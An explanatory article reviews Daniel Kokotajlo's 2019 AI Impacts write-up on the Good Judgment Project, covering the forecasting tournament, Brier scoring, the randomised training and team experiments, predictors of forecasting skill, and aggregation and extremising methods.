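# What the Good Judgment Project Teaches About Forecasting AI: Daniel Kokotajlo's 2019 Review for AI Impacts

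## The review and the forecasting tournament behind it

Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, psychologists at the University of Pennsylvania, led the Good Judgment Project (GJP), a research team that asked thousands of volunteers to put probabilities on world events. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015, and GJP won it. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo reviewed GJP's findings for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. He wanted to know which habits of good forecasters might help people trying to predict advanced AI.

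### The review

Kokotajlo published the review in two parts. The summary page, AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019), is dated 7 February 2019, and AI Impacts last updated it in July 2020. A longer post with the same title (Kokotajlo, 2019) covers the evidence in detail. It appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum on 15 February 2019, and AI Impacts' own copy is dated 2 July 2019.

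Kokotajlo drew on two of Tetlock's books. *Superforecasting* (2015), which Tetlock wrote with the journalist Dan Gardner, describes GJP for general readers, and *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers an earlier, smaller tournament among professional experts. He also used GJP's academic papers, the transcript of a seminar by Tetlock, and an interview with one superforecaster, GJP's term for someone in roughly the top 2% of its volunteers in a given year. Several of the most striking numbers in the review come from *Superforecasting* or the seminar, where readers cannot check the underlying data.

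The summary page opens with fifteen things that go with successful forecasting, "in rough decreasing order of combined importance and confidence":

1. A good record in the same broad domain
2. Making several forecasts on one question, by updating as news comes in
3. Time spent deliberating
4. Working in a team
5. Intelligence
6. Knowledge of the domain
7. A one-hour training module
8. High scores on the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers
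9. Active open-mindedness, a readiness to weigh evidence against one's own beliefs
10. Aggregation, which means combining many people's probabilities into one forecast
11. Precise probabilities in place of words like "maybe"
12. The outside view, which means estimating from the base rate: how often this kind of event has happened in similar past cases
13. "Fermi-izing", or breaking a question into parts that are easier to estimate
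14. Bayesian reasoning, or revising a probability according to how strongly new evidence favours one answer over another
15. Practice

Teams (fourth) and training (seventh) are the two items that GJP tested by assigning people at random. Both rank above aggregation (tenth), the outside view (twelfth) and practice (fifteenth and last). The ranking combines how much a factor matters with how sure Kokotajlo was about it, so a low place can mean either a weak effect or thin evidence. Aggregation's low place is hard to reconcile with GJP's own estimates. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, credited better statistical methods of combining forecasts with a 35% gain over plain averaging, against roughly 10% for training and another 10% for teamwork and prediction markets. The outside view's low place is also surprising, because in the longer post Kokotajlo wants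 forecasters to use it "far more than we would naturally be inclined".

### The tournament

IARPA ran four yearly tournaments. Five university-based research groups entered, including GJP. Each group recruited its own forecasters and devised its own way to elicit and combine their opinions, and IARPA scored all the groups on the same measure. According to *The Superforecasters*, an article in Luckbox magazine, IARPA stopped funding the other university groups after the second year, and GJP continued for two more. GJP therefore competed with the other university groups mainly in the first two years, which are also the years its most detailed papers cover.

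The whole project collected over a million forecasts on more than 500 events, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019). *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 participants made on 199 events in the first two years.

GJP recruited its volunteers through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes them most fully. Entrants needed at least a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. About 83% were men and 76% were US citizens, their average age was 36, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. An "ordinary"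 forecaster in GJP's results is therefore ordinary only compared with other well-educated people who were willing to take a two-hour test so they could answer questions about foreign politics.

The intelligence community chose the questions. One from 2011 asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister, for any reason, before 1 January 2012. Others dealt with the price of oil, clashes in the East China Sea and changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. Most were yes-or-no questions; the rest had three to five possible outcomes or asked what would follow if some condition held. Each had to pass what Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, called the clairvoyance test, which required that someone who could see the future perfectly be able to answer the question without asking what it meant. The superforecaster Kokotajlo interviewed added that a sensible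 first answer was supposed to lie between 10% and 90%, which excluded questions with obvious answers.

In the first two years, questions stayed open for 102 days on average, ranging from 2 to 418. Forecasters could revise their answers as often as they liked until a question closed.

Forecasters earned no money for accuracy. Anyone who answered at least 25 questions received $150 at the end of the first year and $250 at the end of the second, plus a $100 bonus for returning. (Kokotajlo's post describes the volunteers as unpaid, but a footnote on the summary page corrects this.) Forecasters competed for standing on leader boards, which showed the scores of the top 10% in each experimental group, and everyone could see their own score.

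### The Brier score

IARPA and GJP measured accuracy with the Brier score, the sum of the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened. An outcome that occurs counts as 1 and one that does not counts as 0. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gives the event a probability *p* also gives 1 − *p* to its not happening, so there are two gaps to square. With *o* standing for the result (1 or 0):

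Brier score = (*p* − *o*)² + ((1 − *p*) − (1 − *o*))² = 2(*p* − *o*)²

A forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62 if it does not. Zero is perfect, 2 is the worst possible score, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.5. Some researchers keep only the first of the two squares, which halves all these numbers, so scores from different papers are not always directly comparable.

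A forecaster who says 80% every time and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match the frequencies. Four times in five the score is 0.08, and one time in five it is 1.28, so the average is 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.32. Kokotajlo worked out this example to illustrate the scale, and he puts 0.32 at about the middle of the field. A forecaster who says 93% every time and is right 93% of the time averages about 0.13, close to the scores of the best superforecasters.

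Under this formula, forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is *q* but states *p* can expect a score of 2[*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²], which is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*. Raising the number to look decisive, or lowering it to look careful, makes the expected score worse.

Calibration is only part of accuracy. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues split the score into three components:

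Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variability

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies. Resolution measures how well a forecaster separates events that will happen from events that won't. Variability depends only on the questions, not on the forecaster's skill. Suppose the forecaster above gives 80% to every event on a list, and 80% of them happen. The calibration error is zero, but so is the resolution, because every event got the same probability. The entire score of 0.32 is variability. To do better, the forecaster would have to find out which events should get 95% and which should get 30%.

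A single surprise can also give a well-reasoned forecast a bad score. One question from September 2011 was whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. GJP's best forecasters started at roughly 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks went by. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. GJP's trained teams had an average score of 1.44 on that question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Starting from the base rate and lowering the estimate as time runs out is still a sound method, so a score means little until it covers many questions.

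### The headline results

Kokotajlo gives GJP's margins of victory as percentages, and he takes "X% better" to mean a Brier score X% lower. On that reading, GJP's score was 60% lower than the official control group's in the first year and 78% lower in the second. GJP had randomly assigned the control group's forecasters to work alone and without training, and the benchmark was the simple average of their answers. The margin therefore reflects the combined effect of GJP's training, teams, selection of top performers and statistical methods.

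Both percentages come from *Superforecasting*. The 60% also has published support, since Tetlock and colleagues report that margin over the control group, along with 40% over the other teams. The 78% seems less certain. In their 2019 chapter, Mellers and colleagues put the advantage at "as much as 60%", which seems to be an upper limit. The book also says that Doug Lorch, the best superforecaster of the second year, scored 0.14, a little over 60% better than the control group, but one passage seems to imply that he beat GJP's combined forecast. He could hardly have done so if that forecast was 78% better. Kokotajlo noticed this and called it "almost a contradiction", but did not resolve it.

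Even 60% far exceeded the sponsor's hopes. Tetlock (2015) recalled in the second session of *Edge Master Class 2015* that IARPA had set targets of 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% for the four years. GJP passed the fourth-year target in the first year.

The review's second headline is that GJP outperformed a prediction market inside the intelligence community by 25–30%. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. The traders in this one were professional analysts with access to classified information. The figure comes from the same seminar, where Tetlock attributed it to a *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius, who had relied on classified sources. Tetlock added that he could discuss it only because Ignatius had written about it. Kokotajlo's quotation starts after that attribution, so his readers get the number as if it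 were GJP's own finding.

A later study by Goldstein and colleagues compared GJP directly with intelligence analysts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), a literature review by technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and the research consultancy Arb, found that the study supports a narrower claim than the popular one that superforecasters beat spies. GJP's best aggregation method won, by giving more weight to people with good records and then moving the combined probability closer to 0 or 1 (extremising). It used forecasts from GJP's wider pool, not from superforecasters alone. Goldstein's team also picked the method after seeing the results, although they replied that several others came within 2% of it. GJP's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and the plain average of its forecasters did notably worse than the analysts. GJP's advantage was real, but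 a good part of it came from how GJP combined the forecasts, and the analysts' market apparently had too little trading to be a strong competitor.

The third result is that, across all four years, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead. This too comes from *Superforecasting*, not from a paper. At the seminar, Tetlock described a larger gap, 400 days against about 80, based on curves that the psychologist Mark Steyvers had drawn. Kokotajlo found the accompanying graph hard to interpret.

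Published figures show something similar over shorter periods. In Mellers and colleagues' second-year results, for questions open at least a month, superforecasters averaged 0.25 in a question's first week. Ordinary forecasters working alone needed until the last week to reach 0.24 with training, or 0.26 without it. But ordinary forecasters in teams reached 0.16 by the last week, so the size of the head start depends a good deal on who counts as regular. Questions in those years were open for 102 days on average, so only a minority can have produced any forecasts 300 days out. Kokotajlo also cautioned that the ratio might not hold for other kinds of question, because information about the weather becomes outdated in days, while information about the climate lasts for decades.

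### The recipe

The review also includes a five-step recipe for forecasting, which Kokotajlo condensed from the fifth chapter of *Superforecasting*. The recipe has weaker support than the scores do. Kokotajlo says he could not tell how much of Tetlock's recommendations came from data and how much from his interviews with superforecasters. The steps are as follows.

1. Break the question down, if its parts are easier to answer rigorously than the whole. One tournament question asked whether investigators would find polonium in the remains of Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader. Some people answered a different question, whether Israel had killed him. The best superforecasters listed the various ways in which polonium could have got into the body, and ended up with a higher probability.
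2. Start from the base rate, for the parts and if possible for the whole question too. Then adjust for the particulars of the case, which Tetlock calls the inside view, but do it cautiously.
3. Look for other perspectives, both on the answers and on the way of dividing up the question. Forecasters can generate some of these themselves, for instance by arguing against their own conclusion.
4. Repeat the first three steps until another round adds little.
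5. Aggregate. The final probability should combine several models, several sets of similar past cases and the opinions of other people, including experts.

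## Randomised experiments on training and teams

The recipe depends partly on what superforecasters told Tetlock, and people who forecast well may be wrong about why they do. The evidence on training and teamwork is stronger because GJP assigned volunteers to groups at random. If a trained group then scores better than an untrained one, differences in talent are an unlikely explanation.

### The design

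In the first year, GJP divided volunteers into twelve groups by combining three training conditions with four ways of working. Volunteers received no training, training in building scenarios, or training in probability. Some worked alone, some worked alone but could see the distribution of the crowd's forecasts, some worked in teams of up to 25 people who shared news and criticised each other's reasoning on a website, and the rest traded in a prediction market. Mellers and colleagues left the market out of their analysis, so their first-year results cover 1,593 people in nine groups of about 177.

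Psychologists had reasons to back each arrangement. People who forecast alone make independent errors, which averaging tends to cancel out. Team members can pool what they know, but they can also fall into groupthink or leave the work to others. Showing people the crowd's forecasts was a compromise, with the risk that they would copy the crowd.

For the second year, GJP dropped the crowd-forecast groups and the separate scenario training, cut the maximum team size to 15, and added elite teams of top performers. People whose group still existed stayed in it, and GJP reassigned most of the others at random. Some of the second year's "untrained" people had therefore taken the scenario training a year earlier, which would make training look less effective than it was. Returning volunteers made up 86% of the participants, so the second year largely continued the first experiment.

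### What the training taught

The first-year modules took about 45 minutes, and later versions stayed under an hour. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes how the modules changed over the four years. Scenario training resembled what intelligence analysts already received. It taught people to question assumptions, identify the main causes, think through best and worst cases, and check that their probabilities added up to 100%. Probability training used the acronym CHAMP: comparison classes (sets of similar past cases), historical trends, averaging, mathematical models and predictable biases.

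GJP merged the two modules in the second year. In the third, it revised the list after watching its best forecasters and added a section on politics. The result was CHAMPS KNOW:

- **C**omparison classes
- **H**unt for the right information
- **A**djust and update forecasts when appropriate
- **M**athematical and statistical models
- **P**ost-mortem analysis
- **S**elect the right questions to answer (in the fourth year, the right level of effort for each question)
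- **K**now the power players and their preferences
- **N**orms and protocols of institutions
- **O**ther perspectives should inform forecasts
- **W**ildcards, accidents and black swans

Trained people did better in all four years. These are the average Brier scores that Chang and colleagues report (lower is better):

| Year and training | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, probability | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
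| First, scenario | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| Second, combined | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| Third, CHAMPS KNOW | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| Fourth, CHAMPS KNOW | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The article's abstract gives the range as 6 to 11%, which leaves out the second year's 12%. The article's text also swaps the trained and untrained groups for the fourth year, but the table and the conclusions both show that trained people did better.

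A gain of 0.04 is modest but large for an hour's work. In the first year, untrained people beat a constant forecast of 50% by only 0.08.

Chang and colleagues included only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year. Mellers and colleagues found that trained people attempted fewer questions in the first year, so the cut-off may have removed more of the trained group, perhaps its less committed members. This probably doesn't explain the result, because Mellers and colleagues also found a clear effect of training when they analysed nearly everyone in the nine groups.

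The other weakness is that the untrained group got no module, so some of the benefit could come from feeling prepared or taking the task more seriously rather than from the lessons. But trained people don't seem to have worked harder. In the fourth year they reported spending 3.7 hours a week forecasting and writing explanations, compared with 4.1 for the untrained group, and the two groups made similar numbers of forecasts in every year.

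The first-year results also make it hard to tell which lesson helped. Among people working alone, those given scenario training did as well as those given probability training, although only the probability module taught comparison classes and base rates. Mellers and colleagues did find probability training somewhat better when they included the team and crowd-forecast groups. The trial is therefore good evidence that a short course in careful forecasting helps, but much weaker evidence that learning about base rates is the reason.

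Practice did less than training. Among untrained people in the second year, veterans and newcomers both averaged 0.39. In the third year untrained veterans scored 0.36, slightly worse than the newcomers' 0.33. Chang and colleagues found no significant gain from having taken part in an earlier year, which fits practice's last place on Kokotajlo's list. (GJP promoted its best forecasters to elite teams each year, so the remaining veterans were a slightly weaker group than they had been.)

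### What teams added

Mellers and colleagues also scored forecasts by when people made them, using questions that stayed open for at least a month. The table gives averages for people without training and with probability training:

| Group | First week, untrained | First week, trained | Last week, untrained | Last week, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
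| Year 1, shown the crowd's forecasts | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Year 1, teams | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Year 2, alone | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Year 2, teams | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Overall, first-year teams beat people who saw the crowd's forecasts, who beat people working alone. Without training, seeing the crowd's forecasts made little difference. Teams had a bigger advantage, and it grew as a question went on. Untrained first-year teams began 0.02 ahead of untrained individuals and finished 0.09 ahead. One would expect this growing lead if much of the benefit came from members sharing news and arguments. Members who posted more comments tended to be more accurate, although the correlation was weak (about 0.2) and good forecasters may have had more to say.

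Every team also received training in teamwork, including how to explain a forecast, give constructive criticism and insist on good evidence. "Untrained" teams missed only the forecasting module. The experiment therefore tested teams with guidance, and colleagues without it might not do as well. Mellers and colleagues also seem to have counted each team member as a separate observation, even though teammates influence one another. That makes the result look more certain than it is, but teams won by a wide margin in both years.

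GJP chose the members of its elite teams on merit rather than at random. It took the 60 best performers of the first year, five from each of the twelve groups, and put them in five teams of 12. In the second year, these teams averaged 0.07 in the last week of a question, less than half the regular teams' score. Their members also worked much harder, averaging 7.8 forecasts per question and 95 questions each, compared with 1.6 and 61 for members of regular teams.

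GJP had no matching group of top performers who kept working alone, so it is unclear how much of the superforecasters' success came from talent and how much from working with other good forecasters, being called superforecasters, or making more effort. Mellers and colleagues point out that the elite forecasters' scores did not fall back towards the average in the second year, although some decline would be normal because top scores partly reflect luck. This suggests that the new arrangement helped, but doesn't show which part of it did.

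### Did training work only by making people update?

The most serious objection to the training result, raised by a reader of Kokotajlo's post, is that the course may just have taught people to update their forecasts more often. GJP carried each forecast forward from day to day until the person changed it, then averaged the daily scores. Someone who updated a forecast after a new opinion poll would therefore score better, even if their first forecast was no more accurate. In the third year, trained people made 4.27 forecasts per question, while untrained people made only 1.90.

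Updating mattered. Mellers and colleagues found that forecasts of 100% were right about 70% of the time when made in the first fifth of the time a question was open, and about 90% of the time when made in the last fifth. From the third year on, the checklist also included an explicit instruction to adjust and update forecasts.

But the yearly pattern doesn't fit the objection well. The gap in updating was by far the largest in the third year, when training brought its smallest gain, 6%. In the second year the two groups updated almost equally often (1.56 forecasts per question against 1.47), yet training brought its largest gain, 12%.

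The average of 4.27 forecasts per question is doubtful. Everyone in the sample had answered more than 30 questions, so it implies more than 128 forecasts per person, but Chang and colleagues give the trained group's average as 113. One of the two numbers must be wrong unless they cover different people.

Chang and colleagues tried to measure the part that updating played with a mediation analysis. This method divides the effect of training into an indirect part, which runs through the number of forecasts per question, and a direct part, which does not. Using scores standardised to allow for the difficulty of each question, they estimated the indirect part at 0.02 in both the first and third years. The whole gap between people with probability training and people without was about 0.12 in the first year and 0.09 in the third, so updating accounted for perhaps a fifth of it. The indirect part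 was not significant in the second or fourth year. (Their discussion counts three years in which updating carried some of the effect, but their results support only two.)

Regressions lead to the same conclusion. Training still predicted better scores in all four years when Chang and colleagues held constant the number of updates and people's cognitive ability. Mellers and colleagues controlled for the date of a person's first forecast and the number of forecasts, and both training and teamwork remained significant in both years. These controls are not as good as random assignment. GJP assigned the training at random, but people chose how often to update, and those who updated a lot may have differed in other ways.

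First-week scores avoid much of the problem, because they leave little time for updating. In the first week of both years, trained people working alone scored 0.04 better than untrained people working alone. Trained teams did much better than untrained teams in the first year but slightly worse in the second, scoring 0.40 against 0.38, where lower is better. Mellers and colleagues found a significant first-week benefit from training across individuals and teams combined in the first year, but not in the second.

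In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied how 515 of GJP's independent forecasters revised their forecasts over all four years. Frequent updaters had better final forecasts, but their first forecasts were no better than anyone else's. People who made small revisions had better first forecasts, and so had less to correct. Smaller revisions accounted for part of training's effect, which suggests that trained people started closer to the right answer. With the frequency and size of revisions held constant, training still lowered a typical score from 0.36 to 0.34.

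These results indicate that updating is a minor part of the explanation. But they all come from GJP's own data, as does the closest thing here to a replication, a comparison of trained and untrained forecasters among each year's new recruits. The trained recruits did better by 10%, 3% and 7% in the second, third and fourth years, but the groups were small and none of the differences was statistically significant on its own.

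### Bias, information and noise

In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) built a statistical model to find out what training changes if it doesn't work mainly through updating. They explain the model's three parts with a game in which people give the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both come up heads.

With no other information, the right probability for two heads is 25%. A player who learns the result of the first toss should say 0% after tails and 50% after heads. Those answers vary with the true outcome, and this variation is *information*. A player who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%, a consistent error called *bias*. A third player, who mistakes the result of an unrelated toss for the first one, will also say 0% or 50%, but this variation is *noise* because it has nothing to do with the outcome.

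For real events, the model combines all the relevant evidence, past and future, into one hidden number, *Z\**, and the event happens if *Z\** is above zero. The forecaster works from an imperfect reading of it, *Z*. The three parts are then:

- Bias = mean of *Z* − mean of *Z\**
- Information = covariance of *Z* and *Z\** (how far they move together)
- Noise = variance of *Z* − covariance of *Z* and *Z\**

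Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to GJP's yes-or-no questions, mainly using forecasts from 30 days before each question was settled, to work out how much each part contributed to each improvement. For individuals, training lowered the expected score by about 7%. Less noise accounted for 6.2 percentage points of that, less bias for 0.8 and more information for none. This is further evidence against the updating objection, because if trained forecasters had improved by keeping up with the news, they should have ended up with more information.

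Among trained people, working in a team cut the expected score by 8.1% through less noise, 6.0% through less bias and 3.8% through more information. The extra information mattered most close to the deadline, which fits the way teams pulled ahead in the weekly scores. Satopää's earlier article for INSEAD Knowledge, *The Secret Ingredients of ‘Superforecasting’*, attributes half of GJP's improvement, as a rule of thumb, to less noise and a quarter each to less bias and more information. That roughly fits the results for teams, but not for training, which helped almost entirely by reducing noise.

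GJP had designed the training to correct biases, so this was a surprise. The surprise is partly due to how Satopää and colleagues define "bias". They use the word only for consistently overestimating or underestimating the chance of change, and they count overconfidence as noise. Their result is therefore compatible with the earlier finding by Mellers and colleagues that training reduced overconfidence. Satopää and colleagues suspect that training also helped people turn vague hunches into consistent numbers. Someone who has noticed that 95% means odds of 19 to 1, while 90% means only 9 to 1, is less likely to use the two interchangeably.

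The noise estimate could also be too high. The model gives everyone in a group the same level of bias, so if one person always guesses high and another always guesses low, their differences count as noise. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that the noise estimate could include other patterns the model misses, although the model recovered the right values from simulated data. The method does not always show a large effect from noise reduction. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applies it to language models trained to forecast under different scoring rules. The version trained on the Brier score gained more from information than the other versions did, and changes in noise contributed little to its score.

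If training mainly reduces noise, it should matter most to someone who relies on a single forecaster. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that averaging many people's forecasts also works almost entirely by reducing noise. Training and averaging would then partly do the same job, so a 10% gain for each individual may shrink once someone combines a large group's forecasts.

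## Statistical evidence on individual skill, aggregation and base rates

GJP could randomly assign people to a training course, but it could not randomly assign intelligence or a good forecasting record. The evidence for most of the other items on Kokotajlo's list is correlational, so it can be used to identify good forecasters but not to show what made them good. Aggregation is easier to study because researchers can combine the same forecasts in different ways and compare the scores.

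### Who forecasts well

The main source on individual skill is the 2015 study by Mellers, Stone and colleagues. Its 743 forecasters took part in both of the first two years, made at least 30 forecasts and attempted an average of 121 of the 199 questions. Their average Brier score was 0.30. Someone who gave every possible answer equal probability would have scored 0.53 (above 0.5 because some questions had more than two answers). People chose their own questions, so the researchers compared each person's score with other people's scores on the same question.

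Differences in skill appeared early and lasted. After the first 25 questions closed, Mellers, Stone and colleagues identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters, who had each answered about 15 of those questions. The groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart over the rest of the two years.

The review cites *Superforecasting* for a correlation of 0.65 between people's accuracy in one year and the next, and for the finding that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status. If accuracy were pure luck, the correlation would be near zero and only about 2% would have stayed in the top 2%. But GJP moved superforecasters into elite teams after they qualified, so the 70% partly reflects better working conditions. Those conditions may also explain why superforecasters' average score held steady even though about 30% lost their status.

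These are the main correlations that Mellers, Stone and colleagues found, with the signs reversed so that a positive number means better forecasts:

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 0.49 |
| Deliberation time (second year only) | 0.30 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Raven's matrices (an intelligence test) | 0.23 |
| Political knowledge (two tests) | 0.18 and 0.20 |
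| Probability training | 0.17 |
| Cognitive reflection test | 0.15 |
| Active open-mindedness | 0.10 |
| Number of questions attempted | −0.07 |

(The article's text also gives a correlation of 0.59 between political knowledge and accuracy. In the table of results, 0.59 is the correlation between the two knowledge tests.)

A model that combined intelligence, knowledge, open-mindedness, training, teamwork, updating and deliberation had a multiple correlation of 0.64 with accuracy, so it accounted for about 41% of the variation between people (0.64 squared). Mellers, Stone and colleagues note that the correlation would be lower on data they had not used to fit the model. It also depends heavily on behaviour that can be observed only once people start forecasting, and intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness alone had a correlation of only 0.31.

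The number of forecasts per question was the strongest predictor, but when Mellers, Stone and colleagues looked only at people's first forecasts, the effect of updating disappeared, while the other associations remained strong. Frequent updating, second on Kokotajlo's list, is therefore good advice for someone who can revise a forecast as news comes in, but it offers little to someone who can forecast only once.

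*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, a later review by Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), supports Kokotajlo's decision to rank past performance first. It sorts more than 40 possible signs of skill into five categories, roughly from strongest to weakest: past accuracy, agreement with other forecasters, behaviour, psychological tests and expertise. Kokotajlo ranks domain knowledge sixth, above training, which looks high by comparison. Atanasov and Himmelstein also warn that the links between these signs and skill are correlational, so they are more useful for choosing forecasters than for becoming a better one.

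### Intelligence, "perpetual beta" and rounding

A correlation of 0.23 probably understates how much intelligence matters, because almost everyone in the sample was intelligent. They averaged 8.56 out of 12 on the short Raven's test, compared with 7.07 for a random sample of first-year students at the University of Toronto. They averaged 2.10 out of 3 on the cognitive reflection test, close to the 2.18 of students at MIT. A narrow range of ability lowers the measured correlation between ability and forecasting accuracy. Kokotajlo credits this point, known as restriction of range, to Carl Shulman, who commented on the review.

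The psychologist Robert Thorndike's standard correction gives a sense of the size. If *r* is the correlation in the sample and *u* is how many times more widely ability varies in the whole population, then:

Corrected correlation = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

With *r* = 0.23 and *u* = 1.5, the result is 0.33. The value 1.5 is an illustration, because nobody measured the spread of ability among everyone who might have volunteered.

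Numeracy has a similar problem. It correlated only 0.09 with accuracy, but at least 86% of people got each of the three test questions right, so the test could hardly distinguish more numerate people from less numerate ones. Chang and colleagues, however, found numeracy to be one of the most consistent predictors over the four years. Intelligence may have mattered less with time. The correlation between Raven's test scores and accuracy fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50, possibly because practice and effort partly made up for lower scores.

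In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock writes that the best predictor of becoming a superforecaster is "perpetual beta", a commitment to updating one's beliefs and improving oneself, and that it is about three times as powerful as intelligence. Kokotajlo found no data behind this claim and no definition of perpetual beta that would let anyone measure it. He wrote to Tetlock but had received no answer when he published. The nearest published measure is forecasts per question, whose correlation with accuracy is about twice that of the Raven's intelligence test. But that measure counts revisions, and people can revise often for reasons other than a wish to improve.

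Kokotajlo originally wrote that superforecasters became less accurate when researchers rounded their probabilities to the nearest 0.05, but he changed the figure to 0.1 after a reader pointed out the mistake. The correction weakens the case that superforecasters can use all 101 percentages from 0 to 100, but it doesn't show that the finer distinctions are worthless. If the true chance is *q* and someone states *p*, the expected Brier score is 2(*p* − *q*)² + 2*q*(1 − *q*), so a small error worsens the score very little. For a forecaster whose probabilities were exactly right, rounding to the nearest 0.05 would add about 0.0004 to the average score, and rounding to the nearest 0.1 about 0.0017, which are increases a study could easily miss.

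The review may also overstate how well calibrated superforecasters were. AI Impacts gives them a calibration of 0.01 and takes this to mean that their probabilities were off by 0.01 on average. If the figure is the calibration part of the Brier score, it is a squared difference, so the typical error would be closer to 0.1.

### Weighting and extremising

GJP's algorithm weighted people's forecasts before extremising the result. AI Impacts found two descriptions of the weights. They favoured people who had good records and updated often, according to GJP's website, or people who were more intelligent and open-minded, according to Tetlock's slides.

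Satopää and colleagues later tested a version based on records and updating:

Weight ∝ accuracy^*b* × updating^*c*

Accuracy here is 1 minus the person's average Brier score on the halved scale. Someone who gave 50% and 70% to two events that both happened would have an accuracy of 0.83. People with no record got 0.75, the accuracy of always saying 50%. The updating term reflects how often the person had revised the forecast. The exponents *b* and *c* lie between 0 and 1 and set how much each factor counts, with 0 meaning not at all. This favours good forecasters fairly gently, since even with *b* at 1, an accuracy of 0.95 gives only about 1.3 times the weight of no record.

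Extremising then changes the combined probability *p* as follows:

Extremised probability = *p*^*a* / (*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*)

An exponent *a* of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, and a larger exponent moves it closer to 0 or 1. With *a* = 2, a forecast of 0.70 becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84.

Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why this could help. One reason is that probabilities are bounded at 0% and 100%. Someone who ought to say 95% can err upwards by only five points but downwards by much more, so random errors pull the average, though not the median, towards 50%.

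The other reason applies to the median too. Each person knows only part of the evidence and so sensibly makes a cautious forecast, but the group knows more. Suppose two people start at 50% and each finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone who had both pieces would multiply the odds to get 49 to 9, or 84%, which is also what the formula gives with *a* = 2. But if the two people had read the same newspaper article, the right answer would still be 70%, and extremising would make the forecast overconfident.

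The formula also assumes a starting point of 50%. If the two people had started from a base rate of 20% and each had separate evidence that raised it to 30%, their combined evidence would justify a forecast of about 42%. Extremising with *a* = 2 would instead lower the forecast to about 16%. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, a paper on a related method, describes the more precise form of extremising as moving a forecast away from the prior probability.

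Extremising is risky. Moving a forecast from 0.70 to 0.84 improves the Brier score from 0.18 to 0.05 if the event happens, but worsens it from 0.98 to 1.43 if it doesn't. The possible loss is more than three times the possible gain, so the change improves the expected score only if the true chance is above about 0.77, halfway between the two forecasts.

### Was extremising a fluke?

According to Tetlock and colleagues, the algorithm brought GJP its largest single gain, but an expert Kokotajlo interviewed told him that more recent data suggested its success in the tournament had been a fluke. Readers cannot check this because Kokotajlo named neither the expert nor the data. He added that one would expect extremising to bring small gains most of the time and large losses occasionally. This is correct, but extremising can still improve the average score. For example, if events that the crowd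 puts at 70% happen 85% of the time, extremising with *a* = 2 improves the average score by about 0.045.

The analysis by Satopää and colleagues is a better test. Using yes-or-no questions from all four years, they left out one question at a time, fitted each method to the rest, and scored it on the question left out. One method, recalibration, can make the combined forecast more or less extreme and shift it up or down. For untrained people working alone, recalibration by itself did about as well as more complicated methods that also used people's track records or gave more weight to recent forecasts.

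They also tested a method that needs no past results, so its success cannot come from an exponent chosen in hindsight. It estimates how much of the crowd's disagreement comes from noise and how much from different information, and it usually pushes the forecast away from 50%. On forecasts from untrained people working alone, it beat every averaging method tested. GJP's second-year prediction markets did better than this method.

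But the benefit depended on who was forecasting. For superforecasters, plain averaging did as well as the more elaborate methods except close to the deadline. Satopää and colleagues infer that superforecasters had already shared most of what they knew, so their remaining disagreements were mainly noise. This fits Tetlock's remark, cited by AI Impacts, that the algorithm helped ordinary forecasters most. Recalibration also sometimes added noise to forecasts up to two months ahead, probably because it was fitted to chance patterns in the data.

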